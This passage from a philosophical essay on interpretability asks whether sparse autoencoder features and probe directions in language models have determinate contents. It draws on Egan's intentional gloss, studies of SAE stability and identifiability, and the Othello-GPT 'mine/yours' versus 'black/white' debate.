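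She therefore distinguishes mathematical content, such as the numbers in the row, from cognitive content, such as "edge". The theory proper includes the function, the algorithm and the structures that carry it out. It also includes facts about the surroundings, such as that sharp changes in brightness tend to occur at the edges of objects. Egan thinks this is enough to explain how the device helps an animal see. "Edge" belongs to what she calls an intentional gloss, an informal description that connects the theory with the ability it is meant to explain. A gloss also helps researchers keep track of what happens inside the system, and early in a project it can stand in for a mechanism nobody has worked out yet.

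Error is also part of the gloss. In poor light, a shadow may trigger the edge detector. The detector still computes the same function, and its response is a mistake only relative to the task of seeing objects.

Egan also imagines an exact copy of a visual mechanism on a planet where light behaves differently. The copy's states correlate with shadows instead of edges, and tracking shadows helps the local animals see. A textbook author writing for both planets decides that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall, because readers there want to know how they see edges. A causal theory gives no reason to prefer "edge", since every edge on Earth is also an edgedow. Egan concludes that the readers' interests determine which label to use.

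She treats the frog the same way. A researcher explaining the frog's place in its environment would use "fly", while one studying how its visual system works would use "small dark moving thing". Scientists don't use "fly stage" because they write in ordinary language, which has a word for flies.

Egan extends the account to patterns of activation in neural networks, so it applies to direction 31,164,353. The theory proper covers which passages and pictures activate the direction, how later layers use it, and what happens when researchers change it, while the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is the gloss. A researcher might choose "the bridge" when asking what the model has learned about San Francisco, or "the topic" when asking how it keeps a passage on one subject.

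### How much freedom the gloss allows

Egan allows a researcher to read a system's states as stock prices only if the states follow the market, which requires some causal connection with it. Researchers can choose a content to suit their purposes, but only from those that fit these facts, and most don't. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (Heemskerk, 2025) therefore goes too far in describing Egan's gloss as a way of marketing research, governed only by pragmatic principles.

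Orlandi (2026), in the review *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, thinks the facts do more to determine what a state represents. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tire gauge, but in any given use the setting determines which it is. Likewise, the filter in an eye may represent light even if the same filter could have served an ear. This is a good answer to the argument from possible uses, but it helps less with the frog, whose actual setting fits both "fly" and "small dark moving thing". Orlandi replies that being unable to say exactly what a state represents doesn't show that the answer depends on us.

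There is also a problem with Egan's view that vehicles are as real as genes. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies argue that neuroscientists cannot identify a vehicle without assigning it a content. Researchers look for a signal that correlates with something they already have in mind, such as the appearance of a cue, and then revise the signal and the content together. They may start with one cell's firing rate and end up with the timing of its firing, or with the activity of a group of cells. Mace and Roskies expect Egan's position to collapse into either pragmatism about both vehicles and content or realism about both.

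The objection applies more to some AI methods than to others. Researchers start with a label when they search for a probe's direction, but they labeled direction 31,164,353 only after the SAE had found it. Egan's separation of vehicle from content therefore fits SAEs better than brains. Even so, the researchers chose to reward sparse descriptions, and a different choice might have produced different vehicles.

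### More than one way to divide a network

Williams and colleagues question whether there is a correct set of vehicles to find. They object to the assumption behind phrases such as "the true, disentangled features", which they quote from the interpretability literature. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and none of these is the one real level. One researcher can treat the firing of a neuron as a single step in a mechanism, while another treats it as a mechanism made up of channels that open and close.

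Supporters of this view propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The best decomposition may therefore depend on the purpose. A few broad features may work best for blocking dangerous requests, while explaining how a model adds two numbers may require many narrow ones. On this account, feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature into several, is not necessarily a defect.

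The biological examples support a mild pluralism, because organs consist of cells and the two descriptions don't compete. The harder case is descriptions that cut across each other, as a city's postal zones and drainage basins do. Mail carriers need the zones and flood engineers need the basins, and neither is the true division of the city. But only the basins predict where the rain will go, because of the shape of the land. Similarly, researchers choose a question to suit their purpose, but which decompositions answer it well still depends on the network.

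### Doubts about a catalog of features

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher whose 2024 critique Grindrod cites, argues against what Smith calls the strong feature hypothesis. This hypothesis claims that all of a model's representations are directions and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. If both claims were true, a long enough list of labeled features would describe the model completely. Smith accepts that models represent many things as directions but doubts the rest of the hypothesis.

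One of Smith's examples is a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. If a model had a direction for this, no collection of passages would reveal a good label, because the direction would correspond to nothing in the text. To understand the direction, a researcher would have to understand the procedure it belongs to. Smith also found features in small models that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence, but their strongest activations across the whole dataset suggested something more specific. He concludes that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network, and that this use may change with context.

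Smith borrows a further argument from Dennett. Suppose a chess program chooses a move because a search through thousands of positions favored it. The program will have some state that records the choice, but perhaps none that records the reason, which lies in the search as a whole. Dennett calls this kind of representation tacit. A researcher could truthfully write that the program "saw that the bishop was in danger" even if no direction corresponded to that description.

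These arguments count heavily against a complete catalog, but they don't all show that labels are only tools. If a feature's meaning is its use, a researcher can still be right or wrong about that use, and a teleological theorist would agree that labels can be right or wrong. The chess case gives the tool view more support because the label describes what the whole program does, and no single internal state corresponds to it.

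Grindrod's analogy with strips of print shows the limits of another kind of evidence. In it, someone prints every English word on its own sheet of A4 paper and cuts each sheet into ten equal columns. Words that share a column have something in common, but it comes from the font and the way the paper was cut. The same may be true of patterns of activity that share an SAE feature.

But researchers have evidence besides an SAE's success in rebuilding the activity. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is active on both the Greek word for a bridge and a photograph of one, and no one would expect a strip of paper from "bridge" to turn up in both. Grindrod himself grants that the interpretability of features suggests they may be units of meaning.

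### Why some labels work

Some labels predict what a model will do with new text, and interventions based on them succeed, which may seem surprising if labels are only tools. Orlandi objects, on behalf of realists, that if a content helps us pick out the right causes, the simplest explanation seems to be that the state really has that content.

Egan's account supplies a reply. During steering, the later layers compute their results from

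h + αd

where h is the model's activity, d is the direction and α is the size of the push. The label appears nowhere in this expression. Steering succeeds because of the direction and the weights that act on it. Prediction on new text succeeds because the direction keeps company with certain subjects, and that regularity is already part of the theory proper. As Egan puts it, "content doesn't causally explain anything". Success therefore shows that the vehicle is real and leaves its content open.

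Suppose one person labels a switch "kitchen light" and another labels it "light for cooking". Both can correctly predict what will happen when they press it. Their success shows that the switch is wired to that lamp, but not that one of the labels is the true one. A third person who labels it "garage light" will soon find out that this is wrong.

The reply is convincing for "bridge" and "bridge stage", which lead to the same predictions, but less so for "typo" and "code error", since new programs gave evidence against "typo". Egan can agree that "typo" was a bad gloss because it didn't fit the correlations. A realist will answer that fitting the right correlations and uses is what makes a label true. The two sides then disagree only about labels that fit the correlations and uses equally well.

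*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, separates three claims about a sentiment feature: that it predicts whether a text is positive, that researchers can use it to make the model's writing more positive, and that it is part of how the model judges sentiment. Each claim needs its own test. Steering with the feature could make a model write cheerfully even if the model never used that feature to judge a film review, so a successful steering experiment would not justify the label "the model's judgment of sentiment".

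### Explanations already in the network

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend nearly the opposite view. They argue that a trained network already contains explanations of its behavior, and that the researcher's job is to extract them. They reason that the world has regularities, that training data reflects them, and that a network can handle new cases only by learning some of this structure. They call the ideal account of a network's behavior in terms of its learned structure an "ur-explanation".

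This gives them a demanding standard. An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activity layer by layer. Suppose a network adds the whole numbers from 1 to 4 by keeping a running total: 1, 3, 6, 10. A researcher might explain its answer with the formula n(n + 1)/2, whose steps are 5, 20 and 10. The formula gives the right result but is wrong about how the network got there.

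The example also shows that the dispute with Egan is narrower than it looks. Matching the running total settles which algorithm is used, and Egan includes the algorithm in the theory proper, but the total could be a number of apples or of dollars. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on Harding's three conditions to get from algorithms to contents, but Harding allows that these conditions may not pick out a single content.

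Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede a lot to the tool view. They accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts researchers start with and on what they want to do with the result. Even an SAE, which needs no labeled data, assumes that features are sparse and linear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying they call Dmitry's Koan, according to which one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". A network might also use concepts that no human could understand. They conjecture that few important concepts are like this, but say they offer no argument for it. If they are wrong, an English label for such a feature could be at best a rough aid, even though the explanation it stood for was really in the network.

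### Where the four views disagree

The realism of causal and teleological theories, Quine's indeterminacy, interpretationism and the tool view give different answers to four questions about features:

| | Content belongs to the model | No fact settles content | The best interpretation fixes content | Labels are tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the network's activity fix one set of features? | It should, if single states have contents of their own | It may, but the names would still be open | It need not | Different purposes may favor different sets |
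| Do interventions choose between rival descriptions? | Yes, if the descriptions imply different causes or uses | Only if the descriptions imply different physical effects | For Lewis, as part of the evidence; for Davidson, only through behavior | They test the causal account, not the content |
| Does the evidence fix a feature's name? | Yes, given enough about causes, training and use | No | Only if one interpretation of the whole model is best | Only for a given purpose |
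| When does a feature count as a belief? | When it has the content and the role of a belief | Its role may be a fact, but which proposition it expresses is not | The model has the belief, and the feature is at most evidence for it | When calling it a belief helps to explain or predict |

The entries simplify in places. Structural theories of content don't need a single feature basis, because rotating the basis preserves the relations between states. Egan is a realist about vehicles, so she has more reason than Williams and colleagues to hope for a definite set of them. According to Orlandi, Egan's book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) compares saying that someone believes it is raining to saying that an object is at 20°C. The words pick out an inner state much as the number picks out a temperature, and the state need not resemble the sentence. Orlandi objects that the account also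 has to distinguish believing that it is raining from hoping that it is, and that it is unclear what would correspond to a change of temperature scale.

If SAEs with different designs kept finding the same directions in a model, pluralists would have to explain why, but Quine could accept the result without changing his mind. If very different sets of directions were equally good for prediction and control, that would be a problem for anyone who assigns contents to features one at a time.

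Other results would be compatible with all four views. Suppose the test with the invoice, which names the bridge but is about something else, showed that the Golden Gate Bridge feature tracks the bridge and not the topic. Everyone would then label the feature "bridge". A teleological theorist would call this a discovery about what the feature represents, and Lewis would count it in favor of one interpretation of the whole model. Quine would point out that "bridge stage" had passed the same test. Egan would say that researchers had learned what the feature responds to and what it does, and had picked an ordinary word for it.

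## Whether the network's activity fixes one set of features

Describing a network's activity in a different basis changes neither the activity nor the output, so researchers cannot show by algebra alone that the Golden Gate Bridge direction is one of Claude's own units. They rely on sparsity to choose between bases. If a model builds its activity from a few directions at a time, the sparsest description should recover those directions, and separate SAEs trained on the same model should keep finding them.

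Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique (it has no alternatives), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units break down into smaller ones). They think sparse autoencoders do not find such a set.

### Where sparsity can choose a basis

In the two-number network, the sparsity penalty favored the axes over the diagonals when most states lay on an axis. The axes also beat every other rotated basis, which needs two nonzero amounts for such a state instead of one, unless the rotation is a quarter turn, which only swaps the axes and flips a sign. In a basis rotated by the angle θ, a state of length 1 on an axis costs

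|cos θ| + |sin θ|

This equals 1 at 0° and 90° and is larger in between, reaching 1.41 at 45°. The value is lowest at the axes because the activity lies along them. In this case the network does fix the basis, and sparsity only helps the researcher find it.

Now suppose the states form a round cloud, such as a circle of radius 1 with states spread evenly around it. Each coordinate then has an average size of 2/π, or about 0.64, whichever way the axes point, so the average penalty is always about 1.27. An SAE with more than two directions could place several of them around the circle so that each state is close to one, but the circle doesn't determine where the first direction should go.

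### Features that sparsity creates

A sparsity penalty can also favor the wrong directions. Suppose the network has one direction for bridges, (1, 0), and another for fog, (0, 1), and later layers read the two separately. A passage about a foggy bridge gives the state (1, 1). The penalty is 2 if the SAE represents this state with those two directions. If the SAE adds a third direction of length 1 along the diagonal, it can represent the same state with 1.41 units of that direction alone, so the penalty falls to 1.41.

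This can happen even if bridges and fog are unrelated. If each appears in half of all passages, independently of the other, then half the passages contain exactly one of them and a quarter contain both. The average penalty is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1 with the axes alone, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1.41 = 0.85 with the extra direction. An SAE with spare capacity will therefore tend to learn a "foggy bridge" feature. It would fire only on foggy bridges, so a researcher could label it easily, even though the network never treats foggy bridges as a unit.

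Leask and colleagues give a similar example with three colors and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each color and each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE might learn one feature for each of the nine combinations and use only one to describe the same square. The second description is sparser, but it doesn't show that the network represents color and shape separately.

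The same incentive can cause what researchers call feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention an SAE that has one feature for words starting with the letter L and another for the token "lion". If the "lion" direction already includes the component for starting with L, the SAE can describe the word with that direction alone. The general feature then fires on "lamp" and "ladder" but not on "lion", even though the model's activity may contain the same information about the letter L in all three cases. If so, the gap is only in the SAE's dictionary. Anyone who looks for misrepresentation by checking when SAE features fire could therefore mistake the SAE's omissions for the model's errors.

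### Larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues cite a case of feature splitting in which one SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded text characters. To measure how much of the difference between large and small dictionaries comes from splitting, they trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 directions.

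They then moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the smaller SAE then rebuilds the model's activity more accurately, the added feature carried information the smaller SAE lacked. If accuracy drops, the smaller SAE already had that information and now represents it twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so as a shortcut they treated a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, an angle of more than about 45°.

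Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE half its size. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". On text where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's average error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, but this is not an argument against a single correct set of features, because an SAE that omits some features does not contradict one that includes them.

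The evidence against atomic features is more of a problem. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in one of the dictionaries to see whether those directions were combinations of others. The second SAE had 2,304 directions and used about four of them to describe each of the original directions. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

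These parts seem related to the features, but together they accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions, and some of the rest could be specific to Einstein. The second SAE is also trained to find sparse descriptions, so its parts are no more certain to be the model's units than the features it decomposes. Any direction can be written as a sum of others, so the decomposition does not test whether later layers use the Einstein direction as a whole or use its parts separately, which is what matters.

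Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. This sensible advice supports the view that the set of features depends partly on what the researcher wants to do. But it does not show that every size describes the model equally well, because a dictionary with "blue square" in place of "blue" and "square" may misdescribe how the network works.

### Training the same SAE again

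Researchers obviously choose the dictionary size, but the seed, a number that determines the random values an SAE starts from, should not matter at all. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on a layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed.

Two SAEs can learn identical features but list them in different orders, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs the features to maximize their average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder's directions and once on the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

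Some of the remaining features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting when it would fire. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to short pieces of longer words. Among SAEs from nine training runs, an average of about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activity rather than a universal list of the features a model uses.

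This is strong evidence against reading any one dictionary as the model's own list, but weaker evidence that no such list exists. Paulo and Belrose trace the variation to the loss function, which has many local minima (solutions that no small adjustment improves), so training can stop at different solutions depending on where it starts. If one solution is better than the others, the variation shows that training often misses it, and the choice of features is underdetermined in practice. The activity leaves the choice open only if several solutions are equally good and nothing else about the network favors one of them.

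### Unstable features in shared subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They trained 96 SAEs on the seventh layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 were active at a time. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. A feature's reappearance rate is the fraction of those 95 SAEs that contained a match. The average rate was about 0.75, or 71 of the 95.

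Individual features varied widely around the average, with about half reappearing in at least 95% of the runs and about a tenth in 5% or fewer. Removing the stable features made the rebuilt activity much less accurate and the model's next-word predictions much worse, while removing four times as many unstable features had little effect. The unstable features mostly responded to the surface form of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, whereas the stable ones more often responded to phrases and grammatical constructions, such as "no longer".

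Gerasimov and colleagues propose that the unstable features come from different choices of basis within a shared region of the activity. They built an artificial dataset from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty were generic and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs found roughly the right plane. Much as with the round cloud, many different pairs of directions in a crowded plane add up to the same state, so we can identify the plane from the activity without being able to tell which directions produced it.

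It is less certain that the same thing happens in GPT-2. The unstable directions there spread over the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions, while the stable ones used about 620. The main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable features also accounted well for the variation among another's. But a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the variance, so substantial overlap is unsurprising. More convincingly, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize one SAE's unstable features from their directions alone, and it did nearly as well on SAEs it wasn't trained on. The unstable features must therefore have something in common across runs, though the researchers accept that basis choice may not explain all of them.

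Their results also show that an ordinary training run does not find the most repeatable dictionary available. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but the share leveled off at about 8%. The researchers also built an SAE from the features that reappeared most often across many runs and trained it briefly. It had fewer unstable features than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed the network's activity about as well.

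The share of unstable features also depends on the design of the SAE. At a similar level of sparsity, the older type, which uses the sparsity penalty, had almost none (0.3%, compared with 9.8% for the Top-k type), but it accounted for 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Greater repeatability does not necessarily mean greater accuracy, because the penalty can break ties that a simple limit on the number of active features leaves open, and it would break some of them in favor of "foggy bridge" every time.

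### Concepts that lie on curves

Some concepts may correspond to curved shapes rather than directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed in only one respect, such as a day of the week, a temperature or a color. The model's states formed smooth curves and surfaces, which the researchers call manifolds. The days lay in a loop, and the colors lay on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. When the researchers moved the model's state gradually from the average position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, its predictions also changed gradually, so these shapes affect what the model does.

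An SAE can describe a curve in two ways. It can use a small, fixed group of directions that span the space the curve occupies, much as two axes are enough to locate any point on a circle. Or it can tile the curve, giving each stretch its own feature. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs mix the two and use many more features than they need. On the curve that represents years, most SAEs had some features that fired on every tenth year, following the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade.

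They argue that this can explain why SAEs trained with different random seeds learn different features. One SAE might divide the circle of hues into red, yellow, green and blue, while another might divide it into orange, lime, teal and purple. Both could rebuild the model's activity equally well, and each label could correctly describe when its feature fires. The model represents hue, but whether it has a feature for red or one for orange depends on which SAE the researcher trained.

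This is the best case for thinking that the activity sometimes fixes no single set of directions, because if the tilings are equally good, no amount of extra data or training would decide between them. The freedom is still limited, since both researchers have to describe the same circle. The case also fits theories on which a state gets its content from its relations to other states better than theories that assign content to one direction at a time, because orange lies between red and yellow however the SAE divides the circle.

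Researchers could treat the whole curve as the unit. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by whether they tended to fire together or exclude one another, and recovered the groups for temperature, color and political bias. They also found a group they had not been looking for, which tracked how uncertain a scientific measurement was. They regard the method as a workaround because features that respond to several things blur the groups. They also say that calling these shapes manifolds is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

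### When the answer is nearly unique

Mathematicians have studied for decades when data can have only one sparse description. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, apply this work to SAEs. Suppose two people independently train SAEs of the same design on unlimited data from the same source. One gets a dictionary D and amounts z for each state, and the other gets D′ and z′. The design is nearly identifiable if, for practically every state,

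‖z − Πz′‖ ≤ ε₁ and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε₂

where ε₁ and ε₂ are small, and Π is a matrix that only reorders the features and flips the signs of some of them. In other words, both people end up with almost the same directions, and they find the same ones active on the same text.

The two requirements are separate, because agreeing on the dictionary does not guarantee agreement on which features are active. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, any way of assigning sparse amounts has a rival that rebuilds every state just as accurately with different active features. Their construction is easy to follow in two dimensions. Suppose everyone accepts a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), and each state may use at most two of them. Then

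(3, 3) = 3(1, 0) + 3(0, 1)

(3, 3) = 1(2, 1) + 1(1, 2)

Both descriptions are exact and use two directions, yet they share no active feature. (Nelson and colleagues give every direction a length of 1, which changes the amounts but not this result.) This can affect labels, because researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it. Two researchers with the same dictionary could collect different passages and so give the same direction different names.

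The theorem shows only that some dictionaries have this problem. To rule it out, Nelson and colleagues require that the features the SAE uses be different enough from one another. Take the features active on any two typical states and put them together. For any amounts z of those features, the length of the rebuilt state must be close to the length of z:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

The smaller δ is, the closer the directions are to being perpendicular. If z and z′ both describe the same state exactly, then D(z − z′) = 0. Putting z − z′ into the inequality gives (1 − δ)‖z − z′‖² ≤ 0, and if δ is less than 1, this is possible only when z = z′. The dictionary with four directions fails the test because its two descriptions of (3, 3) have a nonzero difference that adds up to the state (0, 0).

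That argument covers one dictionary and exact descriptions. Nelson and colleagues prove a similar result for two SAEs with different dictionaries and small errors. If both satisfy the condition and the data are varied enough, their dictionaries and amounts nearly match, and the match becomes exact as the reconstruction error goes to zero. One requirement is that no two features always occur together, because no amount of data could separate bridges from fog if they were never apart. When the researchers checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, they found that one assumption was too weak and replaced it.

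They then changed the design of the SAE step by step to make it more repeatable. They first allowed negative amounts, so that one direction could serve for a concept and its opposite. Next they added a penalty that pushed the dictionary toward the condition in the theorem, and finally a more powerful encoder. To measure stability, they divided the number of features active in both SAEs by the number active in either. They tested the designs on Pythia-160M and on DINOv2, a vision model:

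| Design | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Top-k SAE | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Negative amounts allowed | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Penalty added | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| More powerful encoder added | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Each SAE used 40 features at a time, so on Pythia-160M the improvement from 0.40 to 0.63 means two SAEs agreed on about 31 of the 40 instead of about 23. All of that gain came from allowing negative amounts. The penalty, the change the theorem most directly supports, increased agreement on DINOv2 but reduced it on Pythia-160M. The more powerful encoder gave the most accurate reconstruction on both models but the least stable features. On artificial data, by contrast, the final design raised the overlap from 0.11 to nearly 1.

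The theorem is valuable because it gives a condition for a set of features to be nearly unique, and researchers can measure how closely an SAE meets it. But so far no SAE has come close to finding a unique set on a real model. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training is the main cause, in which case better methods could still find one. They also note that their result does not guarantee that the features are the true ones.

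### Random networks and random dictionaries

If good scores show that an SAE has found a model's learned features, an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activity. A language model then described each feature and used the description to predict when the feature would fire.

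Trained and random networks often received similar scores, especially in the larger models. But scores fell almost to chance when the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the method does not give high scores to everything. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, since most words are rare, and that random layers largely preserve it. A feature in a random network can then fire reliably on one word and receive an accurate label, which describes a pattern in the text that the network has passed along. In Harding's terms, the activity carries information about the word, but the network has no task for which it could use that information.

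One clear difference between the networks was that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they had become more abstract. In the random models, features remained tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Gerasimov and colleagues found another difference when they repeated their own experiment on a random GPT-2. Descriptions of its features could still score highly, but hardly any of the features reappeared when the seed changed. Repeatability therefore reveals a difference between trained and random networks that interpretability scores can miss.

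Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made the SAE partly random instead. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values during training. In a "soft-frozen" version, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to those values. The soft-frozen SAEs scored close to normal ones on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90), on detecting chosen concepts with a single feature (0.69 and 0.72), and on editing facts in the model's output (0.73 and 0.72).

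This is a serious warning about the scores, but the soft-frozen directions are less random than they sound. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point. In Gemma 2 2B, the main model in the study, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a good deal. The fully frozen versions rebuilt the activity much less accurately, accounting for about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal SAE and 79% for a soft-frozen one. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of the features had descriptions that scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing scores 0.5.

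Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions, most of them rare. Each of the four designs they tried accounted for 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common, while the Top-k design recovered 43%. An SAE can thus rebuild most of the activity without finding most of the features that produced it. The Top-k design did best here even though its features vary a lot with the seed in real models.

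An average interpretability score can also mislead because it gives every feature equal weight. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features with the largest share of total activation were harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. They also treat SAE features as units that researchers construct to match the concepts they care about, at a level of detail they choose. On that account, a feature for all of base64 is too broad for one purpose and right for another, so its score depends on the purpose as well as the model.

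### What a repeatable feature establishes

The best candidates for a model's own units are directions that reappear across seeds, vanish when the network's weights are random, and matter to the model's predictions. Many of the stable features in GPT-2 seem to fit this description, which makes it hard to argue that researchers impose the whole dictionary on the network. The argument that the interpreter chooses the features is strongest where concepts lie on curves and where a larger dictionary offers both broad and narrow features. When a direction appears in only one run, it is often too early to tell whether the network's activity leaves the choice of features open or training failed to find a better set.

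Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs reveal different candidate mechanisms, they cannot both be correct. That is true if each researcher claims to have found the parts that the network itself uses. But two researchers who divide the hue circle differently can both be right about the circle, as long as neither claims that the network uses their boundaries.

SAEs can also agree because of something they share other than the network, such as a sparsity penalty. The same penalty favors learning "foggy bridge" in every SAE, so 96 of them might all learn it. A fairer test would compare SAEs whose training objectives favor directions by different criteria, and then check whether the network's later layers respond to a shared direction as a unit.

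Even a direction that passed every such test could have the wrong label. If 96 SAEs all found the same Golden Gate Bridge direction, their features would fire on nearly the same passages, so the later runs would not help to choose between the labels "the bridge" and "the topic of the passage".

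## Whether interventions choose between rival descriptions

Two descriptions of a state can both fit when it is active but imply different results if a researcher changes it. Researchers might therefore be able to use interventions to choose between labels that fit the same inputs. Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to produce legal moves from lists of Othello games, is a good test case because researchers have described its activity in two ways and supported both with successful interventions.

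### Two ways to read the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, first tried to tell black, white and empty squares apart with linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the network's activity. These probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than probes on an untrained network. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer read the board accurately, so the researchers concluded that the network represented the board in a way that was essentially nonlinear.

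Editing the model's activity to change the nonlinear probe's output for one square reduced the average number of errors in the predicted moves from 2.68 to 0.12, judged by what would be legal on the altered board. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. At the best layer, linear probes classified about 99.6% of squares correctly with these labels, compared with about 75% for black and white. Since roughly half the squares are empty on average, a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the color of every disc would also score about 75%.

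Let s be the color of a disc, +1 for black and −1 for white, and let t be the player about to move, with the same values. There are four cases:

| Disc | Player to move | s | t | st | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | black | +1 | +1 | +1 | mine |
| black | white | +1 | −1 | −1 | yours |
| white | black | −1 | +1 | −1 | yours |
| white | white | −1 | −1 | +1 | mine |

The new label is the product st, and no weighted sum of s and t, even with a constant added, can reproduce it. Suppose that as + bt + c equals st in every row. Adding all four rows gives 4c = 0. Adding the two rows for black discs gives 2a + 2c = 0, and adding the two rows where black is to move gives 2b + 2c = 0. So a, b and c are all zero, which is impossible because st is never zero. Recovering the color from the new label also takes a product, since s = (st)t.

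The black/white and mine/yours schemes still contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is. If the researchers had trained one set of linear probes on black's turns and another on white's, they could have read black and white as easily as mine and yours, because the player to move would have been the same throughout each set.

### What the edits to the board leave open

Nanda and colleagues also intervened by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the network's activity. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method. They took the result as confirmation that the model used each direction as they had interpreted it.

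The result shows that the directions affect the moves, but it doesn't favor "mine" over "black". Each edit changed a square without changing whose turn it was, so turning a black disc white also turned "mine" into "yours" or the reverse, and both descriptions predict the same new moves. The simpler edit mainly shows that the second scheme suits linear tools.

A better test would change t. Once the network has worked out the board, a researcher could change only the activity that encodes whose turn it is. The rules of Othello treat the two players alike, so the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move and which to the opponent. The predictions should therefore switch to the other player's legal moves if later layers use black and white, and stay the same if they use mine and yours. Because this test could distinguish the two schemes, the choice between them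 is underdetermined by the edits to the board but not indeterminate.

Other evidence favors the labels "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the sequence, attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that a network needs only the distinction between "mine" and "yours" to find the legal moves. "This square is black" is therefore probably the wrong label for what Othello-GPT uses, even though it looked like one of the safest labels for any network.

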